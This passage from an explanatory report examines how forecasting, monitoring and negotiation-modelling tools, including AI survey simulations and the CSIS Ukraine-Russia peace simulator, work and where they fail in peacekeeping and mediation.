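UN missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians, according to an inspection that Duursma and Karlsrud cite. Since a raid may last a few hours, a mission that slow would need about three days' warning to arrive in time. A monthly forecast for a district does not predict the day of an attack, but it could still justify a temporary base there for the month if the mission has troops to spare.

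Missions cause part of the delay themselves. Duursma and Karlsrud argue that units gain status from the information they give to mission leaders, so they have less reason to share it with other units. An app built on SAGE was meant to fix this by sending each warning to everyone concerned and asking for recommendations. Sarfati reports that warnings had to pass through many layers first, and that the training was onerous for troops who rotate often. People also worried about whether peacekeepers would be held to account for ignoring a warning. Such accountability is desirable, but it may also give officers a reason not to log warnings.

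Peacekeeping missions sometimes fail to act for reasons that have little to do with information. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant who described a hidden weapons store and suspected a plan to exterminate Tutsi in Kigali. Headquarters refused him permission to raid the store, and the genocide began in April. Dallaire later complained, with reason, that he had no means of gathering intelligence, but in this case he had a specific warning and lacked the authority to act on it.

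A mission can reduce the gap by agreeing on responses beforehand. For each level of warning, the plan would name the unit that moves, the officer who can order it and the time allowed. Exercises would show whether the unit has fuel, a usable road and permission to travel. If it has none of these, the mission cannot stop an attack, even if a better forecast gives it earlier notice.

### Fewer peacekeepers to place

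The number of people serving in multilateral peace operations fell by nearly 49 percent, from 152,803 at the end of 2016 to 78,633 in December 2025, according to *Peace processes and multilateral peace operations*, an annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It fell by 15,818 in 2025 alone. These figures cover regional organisations and coalitions as well as the UN, which had 67 percent of the personnel in December 2025. The three largest UN missions, in South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the DRC, also each had to cut planned spending for 2025/26 by about 15 percent.

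Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) produced the best-known estimate of peacekeeping's overall effect. They used past data to estimate how a mission's budget and mandate change the chance that a conflict starts, grows, continues or returns, then simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. When the simulated UN spent 200 billion dollars on missions with strong mandates, there was up to two-thirds less major armed conflict than without peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer people died.

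That spending would average about 15 billion dollars a year. SIPRI puts the UN's current peacekeeping budget at just under 5.4 billion, so the simulated policy would cost almost three times as much even before adjusting for inflation. The estimate also depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of peacekeepers from the conditions that brought them there. A simple comparison makes missions look less effective than they are if the UN tends to enter the hardest wars, and more effective if it enters mainly where the parties are already tired of fighting. The simulation supports spending more on missions with strong mandates, but it can't be used to decide which towns to patrol from day to day.

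### Where a patrol prevents the most harm

A mission that sends peacekeepers wherever software ranks the risk highest may choose the wrong place, as an invented example shows. Towns A and B each have 1,000 people, and an attack on either town would harm everyone in it. The mission has one patrol.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of attack without a patrol | 40% | 15% |
| Share of that risk a patrol removes | One tenth | One half |
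| Risk with a patrol | 36% | 7.5% |
| People spared, in expectation | 40 | 75 |

Multiplying the number of people by the risk and by the share of the risk that the patrol removes gives 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 40 for A and 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 75 for B. The patrol should go to B, although A is in much greater danger. The patrol may remove less of the risk at A because the threat there comes from a large force with artillery that ignores a few soldiers, while the threat to B comes from a small gang that avoids them.

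The answer depends heavily on the estimated effect of the patrol. Guarding A would be the better choice if a patrol removed more than about 19 percent of the risk there. Attackers may also move elsewhere. If half the attacks prevented in B took place instead in an unguarded town of the same size, the net benefit of guarding B would drop to 37.5 people, slightly less than the benefit of guarding A. A planner who can't tell which of these cases is more likely has no firm basis for choosing either town.

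If the patrol goes to B, the mission must still decide what it owes to A, where 400 people are expected to be harmed. Some people will think that those in the greatest danger should be protected first, even if the patrol can do less for them, while others will want to spare as many people as possible. Both groups can agree that A needs something more effective than a patrol, such as talks with the armed group, a larger force or help for those who want to leave.

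Missions rarely know how much a patrol reduces risk, because they usually patrol the towns that were already the most dangerous. When several towns face similar risks and the mission cannot visit them all in the same week, it can run a fair test by drawing lots for the order of visits and comparing the weeks with a patrol to those without. No town loses protection that the mission could have given, but the planners must drop the test as soon as one town clearly becomes more dangerous.

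### How patrols shape the data

Patrols also collect the data that planners use to choose later patrols. In another invented case, the districts of East and West each have 20 violent incidents a month. A mission has ten patrols, and each patrol records two of the incidents in its district. The mission starts with six patrols in East, only because its base is there. Each month the commander moves one patrol to the district with more recorded incidents.

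| Month | Patrols in East | Patrols in West | Recorded in East | Recorded in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

By the fifth month West looks entirely peaceful, though it is exactly as violent as East. A more cautious commander might divide the patrols in proportion to recorded incidents, but the split would then stay at six and four indefinitely, and each month's data would seem to confirm it. A forecasting model trained on these records would learn the same mistake.

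There is some evidence of this bias in real missions. When Duursma and Karlsrud compared UN records from Darfur with data from media reports, the UN's coverage seemed thinner where it had no peacekeepers. Budget cuts can widen these gaps. In allAfrica's *UN Peacekeeping Missions Under Strain As Funding Cuts and New Threats Grow*, Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN's head of peace operations, warns that base closures and reduced air support have weakened early warning and created blind spots.

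A simple check is to divide the number of incidents by the number of patrols. In the first month this gives two incidents per patrol in both districts, showing that they are equally violent. The check fails once West has no patrols. A mission can avoid this by reserving one or two patrols for places chosen at random from those recorded as quiet. These patrols will often find nothing, and a commander short of troops will be tempted to cancel them, but without them the mission cannot tell whether a district is peaceful or has just stopped being observed.

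Duursma and Karlsrud recommend adding media reports and information from community liaison assistants. Phone reports help, but they have their own bias because young, urban and richer people use phones more. The mission in the DRC gave SIM cards to local security committees to reach more people. Local reports can fill gaps in patrol data, but they put the people who make them at risk.

### Protecting the people who report

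People can identify an informant from a record that contains no name. Suppose a SAGE entry records that on 3 March, in a village of 400 people, a woman in her fifties from the minority community reported that fighters had hidden weapons in the school. About 200 of the villagers are women, perhaps 20 of the women are in their fifties, and three of those 20 belong to the minority. If the patrol log shows that soldiers stopped at a house beside the well that day, anyone who knows the village can work out who spoke to them.

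Duursma and Karlsrud describe this kind of re-identification as one of the main ethical problems of predictive peacekeeping. The risk grows as systems such as Unite Aware combine data on incidents and patrols, because two tables that look harmless separately can identify a person when read together. Hackers may steal the data, and staff with legitimate access may leak it. Hackers could also alter records to mislead a mission about events.

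Sharing reports more widely inside a mission helps it respond but gives more people the chance to leak them. The UN Secretariat has a data-protection policy, but each mission has to decide who may open which records. A patrol planner needs to know the place, time and type of threat, but seldom needs the age or community of the person who reported it. The mission can keep details of the source in a separate file that only a few people can open. For general analysis, it can give the district instead of the village, and publish a count only if it covers at least, say, ten people.

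Because of these precautions, analysts may not see which community the victims belong to, and so may miss that attackers are singling out one group. Sarfati lists the sex, community and age of victims among the details that missions need to collect after an attack. A small team with access to the full records can look for such patterns and share its findings without sharing the individual cases.

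Informants take the greatest risk, often for a mission that cannot protect them. In the heading of his cable from Rwanda, Dallaire requested protection for his informant. Before staff ask villagers for information, they should be able to explain who will see it and what the mission can do if an armed group finds out the villagers provided it.

### Four steps from an explosion to a report

Ceasefire monitoring is becoming a larger part of peace work. The UN Secretary-General reports that comprehensive peace agreements are at their lowest level in decades, according to *تقرير أممي يطالب بضبط عمليات الأمم المتحدة للسلام* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Temporary truces are taking their place, and he wants the UN to make better use of new technology to support them.

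A monitor first has to detect that something happened, and each kind of sensor has gaps. A fixed camera works day and night but covers only one place. A drone can follow a long ceasefire line, but bad weather, jamming or gunfire can stop it, and dense forest hides much of the ground. Satellite images can show new craters or vehicles, usually some time after the event. Sound sensors work in the dark and can pick up guns that are out of the cameras' view.

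Several microphones can also locate a gun. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone one kilometre farther from the gun than another records the shot about three seconds later. The time difference between two microphones places the gun somewhere along a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the gun should be where the curves cross. Wind, hills and echoes shift the result. If the error is one kilometre and the opposing trenches are 400 metres apart, the microphones cannot show which side fired.

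The monitor must then *classify* the event. A loud bang may be an attack, a training exercise, a mine set off by an animal or blasting in a quarry. Software can compare the sound with recordings of known weapons, but it may classify sounds poorly if they come from a weapon or valley missing from those recordings.

*Attributing* an event means establishing who was responsible, which involves several separate claims. Monitors may know where a shell came from but not which unit fired it, or which unit fired it but not whether its commanders gave the order. A splinter group can fire from land that a larger force controls, perhaps to wreck the truce. Challenges Forum warns that the spread of small armed drones makes attribution even harder and threatens the viability of ceasefires.

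In the last step, the monitor *reports* the finding to the parties, the mediator or the public. Each earlier step adds uncertainty. If detection is right 95 percent of the time, classification 90 percent and attribution 80 percent, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 68 percent of the time. A report that gives only the 80 percent figure overstates how reliable the conclusion is.

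### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, kept unarmed civilian monitors in Ukraine from March 2014 to March 2022. The monitors used patrols, cameras, drones, sound sensors and satellite images along the line of contact in the east. Their daily reports listed explosions and bursts of gunfire, and specified whether monitors had seen them, only heard them, or recorded them on camera. The reports also gave the direction of fire and the type of weapon where possible, and described an explosion as undetermined when the evidence was too weak.

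The OSCE monitors reported facts and did not assign blame. This helped them work on both sides of the line, where they needed the cooperation of the people at the checkpoints. Critics could fairly object that a side that broke the ceasefire every night faced few consequences. Readers could often infer the culprit from the direction of fire, but their conclusion did not carry the monitors' authority.

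The mission's totals were easy to misread. A long exchange of machine-gun fire over an empty field could add dozens of violations, while a single shell that killed a family added one. New cameras also recorded explosions at night that patrols would have missed, so the count could rise when the fighting had not. To compare two months properly, a reader would need to use recordings from the same cameras in both and count casualties separately.

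The mission closed after Russia's full-scale invasion because Russia would not agree to extend its mandate. Later in 2022, a court in Russian-controlled Luhansk sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian staff to 13 years in prison. Local employees of a monitoring mission can face the same danger as informants, including after their international colleagues have left.

### What a false attribution can set off

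Suppose a splinter group fires a rocket from the government's side of the line and kills 12 people in a market in a government-held town. The monitoring software wrongly places the launcher one kilometre inside rebel territory, and the monitors blame the rebels. The government suspends a prisoner exchange and shells a rebel position. The rebels know they did not fire the rocket, so they see the shelling as unprovoked and the report as proof that the monitors are biased. They fire back and close their roads to the monitors. Sensors now record real violations by both sides, and the monitors have less evidence of how the fighting began.

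Even a small error rate can make such a sequence likely over time. If a system attributes 200 incidents a month with 95 percent accuracy, it produces 10 wrong attributions a month, or 120 a year. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of provoking retaliation, the chance of at least one retaliation in a year is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 percent. Attributing only the 20 most serious incidents each month, at the same accuracy, would lower that chance to about 22 percent. However, serious incidents are more likely to provoke a response, so attributing them also requires stronger evidence.

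Monitors can protect themselves by stating a separate level of confidence for each part of a finding. For example, "the rocket came from the east" and "the rebel command ordered the attack" need different evidence. Monitors can also show both sides the evidence before publicly naming the party responsible, so that a wrongly accused party can point out mistakes. Investigators should secure the site first, because a guilty party could use the time to move the launcher.

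Never naming the side that broke a ceasefire carries a different risk. If violations have no consequences, the side that respects the ceasefire loses ground and may stop respecting it. The case for naming a violator is strongest when several independent kinds of evidence agree and someone is ready to respond to the finding without using force. When the only evidence comes from a single sensor, it is better to record responsibility as "undetermined", even if both sides complain.

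### Lebanon and two harder cases

In Lebanon, monitors meet with the parties through a mechanism, chaired by the United States, that oversees the cessation of hostilities of 27 November 2024 between Israel and Lebanon. The United Nations reports that its peacekeepers hosted six of the meetings between May and October 2025. These meetings let the parties dispute an allegation before they respond with force. But the United States is also Israel's main arms supplier, so a finding in Israel's favour may persuade few people in Lebanon, however good the evidence.

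With UN support, the Lebanese army deployed almost 10,000 troops in the south and cleared more than 400 abandoned arms caches. Finding a cache does not establish whether it was filled before or after the ceasefire. The UN force has meanwhile lost some of its traditional surveillance equipment and has had to cope with the rapid spread of very small drones.

Elsewhere, monitors struggle to reach the areas they are supposed to watch. In Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, drone warfare forced peacekeepers to abandon key positions, and allAfrica reports serious doubts about how they can keep monitoring the demilitarised zone. In eastern DRC, the UN is preparing for a ceasefire oversight and verification mechanism that has yet to deploy. The UN has sent a team to assess conditions in the town of Uvira, and in early 2026 one of its helicopters landed at Goma airport for the first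 time since January 2025.

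## Modelling the parties' interests before a negotiation

A mediator can use a truce to work out which terms both parties might accept. Software can compare thousands of combinations of terms, but someone has to enter what each party wants, and cameras and incident logs don't record that.

### The range of possible agreement

In the earlier oilfield example, the government needs at least 55 percent and the other side at least 30, so the range of possible agreement is a government share of 55 to 70 percent. Each party's minimum is its reservation value, which depends on what it expects if the talks fail. Negotiators call this fallback the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

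In a war, the fallback if talks fail is usually more fighting. Suppose A and B are fighting over a region that each values at 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, B has a 40 percent chance, and each would suffer losses worth 15 from the fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better than war for both. The width of that range, 30, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

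The range can vanish if both sides are too optimistic. If A puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and B puts its own at 60, A wants at least 65 and B at least 45, which is more than there is to divide. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* summarises a common view among scholars that fighting gives each side information about the other's strength. The estimates may then converge and a range may open, but only after many people have died. A mediator with an outside estimate of the military balance might help the parties converge sooner, if they believe it.

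When the parties negotiate over several issues, they can also gain by trading concessions. If one side cares mostly about a border and the other mostly about money, both do better when each gets more of what it cares about than when they split both issues down the middle. A deal is efficient, or *Pareto optimal*, if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off.

### Outcomes that no party would leave

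In the graph model for conflict resolution, an analyst lists the parties and the choices open to each, combines the choices into possible outcomes, and ranks the outcomes by each party's preferences. The outcomes do not need numerical values. Software then checks, for each outcome, whether any party would want to move away from it.

In a hypothetical siege, a government can keep its artillery around a town or withdraw it, and an armed group can keep attacking or stop. These choices give four possible outcomes.

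| Outcome | Artillery | Armed group | Government's ranking | Group's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Stays | Attacks | 3rd | 3rd |
| Government yields | Withdraws | Attacks | 4th | 1st |
| Group yields | Stays | Stops | 1st | 4th |
| Ceasefire | Withdraws | Stops | 2nd | 2nd |

Under the simplest test, *Nash stability*, an outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing its own action, ignoring how the other might respond. Fighting is stable because a side that stopped alone would get its worst outcome. The ceasefire is unstable because the government could get its favourite outcome by bringing back its guns, and the group could get its own favourite by attacking.

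*Sequential stability* also accounts for the other side's reply. If the government brought back its guns, the group would resume its attacks, since it prefers fighting to yielding alone, and the government ranks fighting below the ceasefire. The same reasoning applies to the group, so the ceasefire passes this test. Fighting also passes, but the two one-sided outcomes fail. A mediator can conclude that a ceasefire might hold once in place, but that neither side will move first, so both have to move at the same time.

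A looser test, *general metarationality*, counts any reply the other side could make, even one that would hurt the side making it. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) applies both tests to the 1995 negotiation that merged two rival DVD formats. A working group of computer companies could have punished the manufacturers throughout, so the looser test gives the same result for every phase of the talks. Sequential stability gives different results for different phases because it depends on whether the group would have wanted to punish them. Mediators have to make the same distinction between ability and willingness when a party threatens to do something that would also ruin itself.

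Kato also adds actions that change only what the parties believe, such as announcements, military exercises and leaks. In the siege, a leaked report that the group has run out of ammunition could persuade the government that no attack would follow if it brought back its guns. The government would then no longer judge the ceasefire stable, although nothing around the town had changed. In general, a party never judges fewer outcomes stable after seeing evidence that an opponent can respond, or more after seeing evidence that it cannot. This result assumes that evidence only accumulates, so it does not cover rumours that are later disproved.

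Software helps because each added yes-or-no choice doubles the number of outcomes. Ten choices give 1,024, too many to check reliably by hand. The method also allows for a party that cannot compare some outcomes or ranks them in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that the main relationships between the tests hold even for such a party.

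The rankings still come from an analyst's judgement, and one mistake in them can reverse the result. If the government secretly prefers fighting to the ceasefire, the group's reply no longer deters it, and the ceasefire fails.

### Dividing several issues with Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed the Adjusted Winner procedure to divide several issues between two parties. Each party spreads 100 points over the issues according to how much it cares about each one.

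| | Territory | Security | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's points | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B's points | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The mediator first gives each issue to the side that put more points on it. A gets territory and B gets revenue. Both sides put equal points on security, so it goes to B under the rule in Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues' *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015). A then has 50 points and B has 70.

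Next, the mediator moves issues, or parts of them, from the side that is ahead to the other until the totals match. The transfer starts with security, the issue on which the two sides' points are closest, because B then loses the fewest points for each point that A gains. If a share x of security moves to A, the totals match when 50 + 30x = 70 − 30x, so x is one third. A ends up with territory and a third of security, and B with revenue and two thirds of security. Each side has 60 points by its own count.

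Splitting every issue in half would have given each side 50. The procedure gives each side 10 more by assigning it the issues it values more than the other side does, and no division has a total above 120. Aziz and colleagues prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is efficient, gives both sides equal satisfaction and splits at most one issue.

The method makes two strong assumptions about the issues. The first is that each can be divided, so that a third of security could mean, for example, command of one border post out of three. The second is that the value of one issue doesn't depend on how the others are settled, so that territory is worth 50 points to A whoever holds the hills above it. The procedure also takes no account of what either side could get by fighting. If A expected a war to be worth 65 points, it would reject this division even if it were fair.

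Divorcing couples have used Adjusted Winner, and a law firm has licensed it. Aziz and colleagues cite research finding that the agreement between Israel and Egypt during Jimmy Carter's presidency came very close to what the procedure would have predicted. Researchers made that comparison years later, when they already knew which concessions each side had made, so it is weak evidence that the procedure would have helped at the time.

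### When the parties misstate their interests

If B learns A's points, perhaps from a leaked memo, it can do better by lying. Suppose B reports 49 for territory, 30 for security and 21 for revenue. Territory still goes to A, by 50 to 49, and revenue still goes to B, by 21 to 20. But the reported totals are 50 and 51, so the mediator moves only a sixtieth of security to A, which gives each side 50.5 reported points. By its true values, B has all of revenue, worth 40, and nearly all of security, worth 29.5, for a total of 69.5.

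A may also misreport its points. If A knows B's true points and reports 31, 30 and 39 while B sends its false report, each side gets the issue it cares less about.

| Reports | A's true points | B's true points |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 60 | 60 |
| A honest, B reports 49, 30, 21 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| A reports 31, 30, 39 and B reports 49, 30, 21 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, A has revenue and two thirds of security, and B has territory and the other third of security. Both would have done better by splitting everything in half. If they swapped packages, each would have 60 points. The mediator sees a balanced result of 59 reported points each and has no sign that anything is wrong.

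Aziz and colleagues studied the effects of such lying. A side that reports honestly gets at least half of its own total, whatever the other side reports. With a suitable rule for ties, there are also pairs of reports where neither side would gain by changing its own, and in these cases the division is efficient and has at least three quarters of the total value of the honest one. The 40–40 result is not such a case, because either side would gain by changing its report. But parties to a war may have poor information about each other and only one chance to report.

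Secrecy makes lying riskier. If A's true points were 45, 25 and 30 and B sent the same false report, B would win most of its points on territory, which it doesn't much want, and finish with about 44 true points instead of the 56 it would have got by being honest. A mediator who collects the points separately and keeps them secret therefore gives both sides a reason to be honest, which they lose if the points leak.

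Misstatement causes the same trouble in simpler models. If the government in the oilfield case claims a minimum of 65 percent and the group claims 40, software that accepts both figures finds no possible agreement, although a wide range exists. In Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, Charlie Posniak, whose team is designing a workflow for negotiators, names deliberate misrepresentation as one of three technical challenges for such tools. A better program may catch a report that contradicts a party's past conduct, but it cannot catch a consistent lie about something only the party knows.

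### Why a fair division may not hold

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that even honest states may fight when both would prefer a settlement, because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. This is called the *commitment problem*. If an agreement would make one side stronger, that side may later demand more, so the other may decide to fight now instead.

The division that gave A and B 60 points each has exactly this weakness. B gets the revenue and most of the security arrangements, so B can buy weapons while A holds land that it may be unable to defend. Let fighting on be worth 40 to A. If A signs and B keeps the agreement, A gets 60, but if B rearms and attacks, A gets 25. With p as the chance that B keeps its word, signing is better for A when

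60p + 25(1 − p) > 40

which is true when p is above 43 percent. If foreign peacekeepers would limit A's losses, so that an attack left it with 35 instead of 25, A would need to be only 20 percent sure. A guarantee can therefore make an agreement possible without making B any more trustworthy.

CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* argues that guarantees are critical because Kyiv cannot know whether Moscow wants peace or a pause before seizing more land. It criticises the American plan of November 2025 for relying mainly on the threat of economic sanctions. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* finds that most ceasefires have minor failures within 10 days and that larger failures tend to come between 65 and 193 days. A tool that scores how satisfied the parties are on the day they sign does not account for what they will be able to do six months later.

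### Seabed mining and the Dayton maps

The best-known success for a computer model in a negotiation came in talks about mining at the UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Delegates had to decide what companies would pay an international authority for mining metals on the deep seabed. Nobody had run such a mine, but a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model of a mine's costs and revenues, and delegates used it to compare proposals.

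This was useful because delegates who argue only about the size of a payment may miss that its form matters as much. Suppose a mine makes a profit of either 200 or nothing in a year, with equal chances. A fixed fee of 50 and a half share of the profit would both bring the authority an average of 50 a year. But with the fixed fee the company loses 50 in every bad year, while with the profit share the authority gets no income in those years.

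According to James Sebenius, who served in the US delegation and later wrote about the talks, the model helped delegates see which proposals would make mining unprofitable and accept payments that rose with profits. His account is well informed, but nobody can rerun the conference without the model to check it, and Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who led the talks on financial terms, may deserve much of the credit. A further agreement in 1994 set the detailed payment rules aside. The main lesson is that delegates trusted the model because it came from outside the delegations and both rich and poor countries could put their own proposals into it.

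At Dayton, Ohio, where the parties to the Bosnian war negotiated in November 1995, American staff used digital maps and a program that simulated flight over the terrain. In his memoir *To End a War*, Richard Holbrooke, the chief US negotiator, describes a dispute over a corridor to Goražde, a government-held town inside Serb territory. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, had offered a narrow strip. He accepted a wider one after seeing on the screen how mountainous the land was.

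The maps also caused a crisis. The parties had agreed that a federation of Bosniaks and Croats would hold 51 percent of the country and the Bosnian Serbs 49 percent. When Milošević learned that a series of concessions had raised the federation's share to about 55 percent, he demanded land back, and the talks nearly failed. Accurate measurement made the agreement harder to reach that week, but discovering the discrepancy after the signing could have been worse.

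The evidence that the terrain program changed the corridor is fairly good, since a participant describes the offer before and after. This doesn't show that the program ended the war. It settled a question of geography for leaders who already had strong reasons to agree, because NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces that summer, Croatian and Bosnian troops had taken a lot of land, and sanctions were hurting Serbia.

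### The Ukraine–Russia simulator

CSIS's online *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* lets anyone try out terms for a peace agreement. It offers 20 items on territory, security, economics and justice, such as limits on the Ukrainian army, the easing of sanctions and trials for war crimes. A user drags items into a draft and sees how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe might react. The 20 items allow more than a million combinations, although some items exclude each other, such as granting Ukraine NATO membership and having it renounce membership.

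CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes a method that bases the scores on a survey. Researchers used AI to help extract the 20 items from peace proposals published since January 2024. They then asked policy specialists and people close to the negotiations to score, from 0 to 10, how well each item would satisfy each party and how willing that party would be to compromise on it. A statistical model corrects for disagreement between the experts. The simulator also sets a minimum level of satisfaction for each party, derived from its BATNA, below which it would probably leave the talks. Press coverage tends to give the impression that the scores come from past agreements instead. For example, IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in *The Economist*, lists a database of 374 peace agreements among the project's sources.

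In a related CSIS study, researchers gave a language model an archive of 333 agreements from 1989 to 2018, along with 79 news articles, and asked it for three possible settlements between Russia and Ukraine. The "minimalist" settlement was short, but it required Russia to withdraw its forces from Ukraine, perhaps the largest concession of all, in return for almost nothing. The "comprehensive" one included a mutual defence pact between the two countries. An archive of signed agreements shows which clauses are common, but it doesn't contain the parties' reservation values or any record of the talks that failed.

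An overall satisfaction score can also hide the term that would lead a party to reject a deal. If a party scores three items at 9, 8 and 8 and a fourth at 1, the average is 6.5, above a minimum of 5. But if the fourth item requires it to recognise the loss of its territory, it may refuse the whole package. The experts' separate scores are therefore more useful than any total. For example, the experts rated Ukraine's satisfaction with a cap on its army close to zero.

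CSIS compared the experts' answers with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. It prompted the model to answer as the national leaders, asked each survey question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. The model's answers matched the experts' in ruling out NATO membership for now and any formal recognition of Russia's occupation. But they showed Moscow as much less flexible about Ukraine's rearmament, and Western access to Ukrainian resources as close to a red line. A month later, CSIS reported very positive AI survey results for large Western investment in Ukrainian resources. The two results may concern different parties or question wordings, but they suggest caution about any single score. Averaging 1,000 answers reduces random variation but does not remove a bias that all the answers share.

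The November 2025 plan offered a partial test. CSIS concluded that the plan's terms on territory, the Ukrainian army and amnesty were the most likely to make it fail. A year later, according to Defence24, negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States were meeting again after a nine-month break, and territory and the conditions for a ceasefire were still the main topics. This fits the CSIS assessment, but someone who followed the news closely could have made the same assessment without a simulator.

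None of these accounts identifies a term that a negotiator changed because of the simulator. Its clearest benefit so far is that analysts have to state their assumptions item by item, so others can dispute them. The parties would find it hard to use the simulator as a shared model during negotiations. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that the laboratory behind it has Pentagon funding, which would give Russian negotiators an obvious reason to reject its results.

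### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has spent decades selling and publishing forecasts of how political disputes will end. For each forecast, experts place each party's preferred outcome on a scale and estimate the party's influence and how much it cares about the issue. In an invented dispute over a region's autonomy, for example, 0 would mean no autonomy and 100 would mean independence.

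| Party | Position | Influence | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| President | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Armed group | 90 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |

Each party's weight is its influence multiplied by its interest. A simple forecast is the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. In this example, it is the president's position, 40. Bueno de Mesquita's model also simulates rounds in which the parties press one another to change their positions.

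The results depend heavily on the inputs. If an expert raises the army's interest from 0.5 to 0.9, its weight becomes 90 out of 170 and the median drops from 40 to 10, while the weighted average falls only from about 44 to 36. Two honest experts could easily differ by that much about an army's interest.

Stanley Feder, who used the model at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reported that its forecasts were right about as often as the agency's ordinary analysis but were more specific. That helps a negotiator, who needs to know more than that "some autonomy" is likely. Admirers often credit the model with 90 percent accuracy, a figure that goes back to Feder, but this suggests a much larger advantage than he described. The figure alone also doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the model and how much from the experts who supplied the inputs, who knew a great deal themselves.

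Independent comparisons have been less favourable. *The European Union Decides* (2006) tested several models on disputed points of EU legislation. A weighted average of the parties' positions did at least as well as more elaborate methods, including one of Bueno de Mesquita's models. This result does not settle how the models would compare on a ceasefire, because EU governments expect to keep bargaining with each other, which makes outcomes near the average more likely than in war. In 2011 Jason Scholz and two colleagues tried to rebuild Bueno de Mesquita's model from his publications and found that the descriptions left important steps unclear, which keeps outsiders from reproducing the model and testing it properly.

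More recently, UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that also summarised *The Economist*, credited the model with predicting that talks on Ukraine would begin in 2025. By then the United States had a president who had promised to end the war quickly, so many people expected talks. One correct forecast of a likely event is little evidence of the model's accuracy. A convincing record would list every forecast with its date, including the failures, and compare each with the weighted average of the same experts' inputs. Until such a record exists, a mediator can reasonably use the model to organise experts' opinions, but should not treat 90 percent as the chance that its next forecast is right.

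### Terms drafted for one side

All these methods assume an analyst who wants to satisfy every party. At the AI Journey conference in November 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev suggested asking AI how a draft could better reflect Russia's position, which serves only one party. He added that Russian models could help prepare "geopolitical breakthroughs".

News outlets disagreed about what Kirill Dmitriev had admitted. UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* presented his statement as proof that he was using AI on the Ukraine agreement, but the words it quotes are about agreements in general. *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, from the Romanian outlet Gândul, is more accurate because it leaves open whether he was using AI on that agreement.

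People have long drafted one-sided terms without AI. Drozdiak, Nardelli and Parker (2025) report that the 28-point plan of November 2025 came mostly from weeks of negotiation between Dmitriev and the American envoy Steve Witkoff, without Ukraine. Kyiv Post's *US 28-Point Ukraine Peace Proposal Rooted in Russian ‘Non-Paper,’ Reports Say* relays accounts that the plan drew on an informal Russian document, and that some senior US officials privately thought the Russian terms unacceptable to Ukraine. Neither report mentions AI, but both show how much a party can gain by writing the first draft, because the other side must then use time and goodwill to get terms removed.

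A party can legitimately ask a tool to strengthen its own side of a draft, as every delegation's lawyers already do. A clear statement of what a party fears can also help the other side find a trade. Small delegations may benefit most because they have fewer lawyers. But a party harms its own interests if it improves its terms without checking whether the other side could still accept them.

In the oilfield example, a deal in the middle of the range would give the government 62.5 percent and the armed group 37.5. If software helps the government estimate the group's minimum at 30, it may offer 31 and hope to keep 69. If the true minimum is 34, the group refuses and the war goes on, although an offer of 37.5 would have suited both sides. If the estimate is right and the group accepts, it gains almost nothing from peace. A slight improvement in its military prospects would then make fighting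 more attractive than the agreement, and the commitment problem would return.

Closed governments may also benefit more from these tools than open ones. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Michigan Public that adversaries of the United States have an advantage because Americans "publish everything" and their adversaries do not. An opponent's software can use speeches, leaked memos and parliamentary debates to estimate a democracy's minimum terms, but there is much less such material on a closed government. Stefan Heumann, a German technology-policy expert, said in the same report that AI will not solve the problem of finding out what closed societies such as Russia or North Korea intend.

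If both sides use such tools, each may arrive with a longer and better-argued list of demands, and the talks may take more time. A mediator can respond by keeping control of the draft and asking both delegations to comment on the same text, so that neither starts from the other's version. The mediator can also give both sides the same model, as at the law of the sea conference, and ask each to test its proposals against the other's interests as well as its own. A delegation that wants an agreement can do this privately by asking Dmitriev's question and then asking why the other side would sign.

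## Consulting the public and drafting compromise texts

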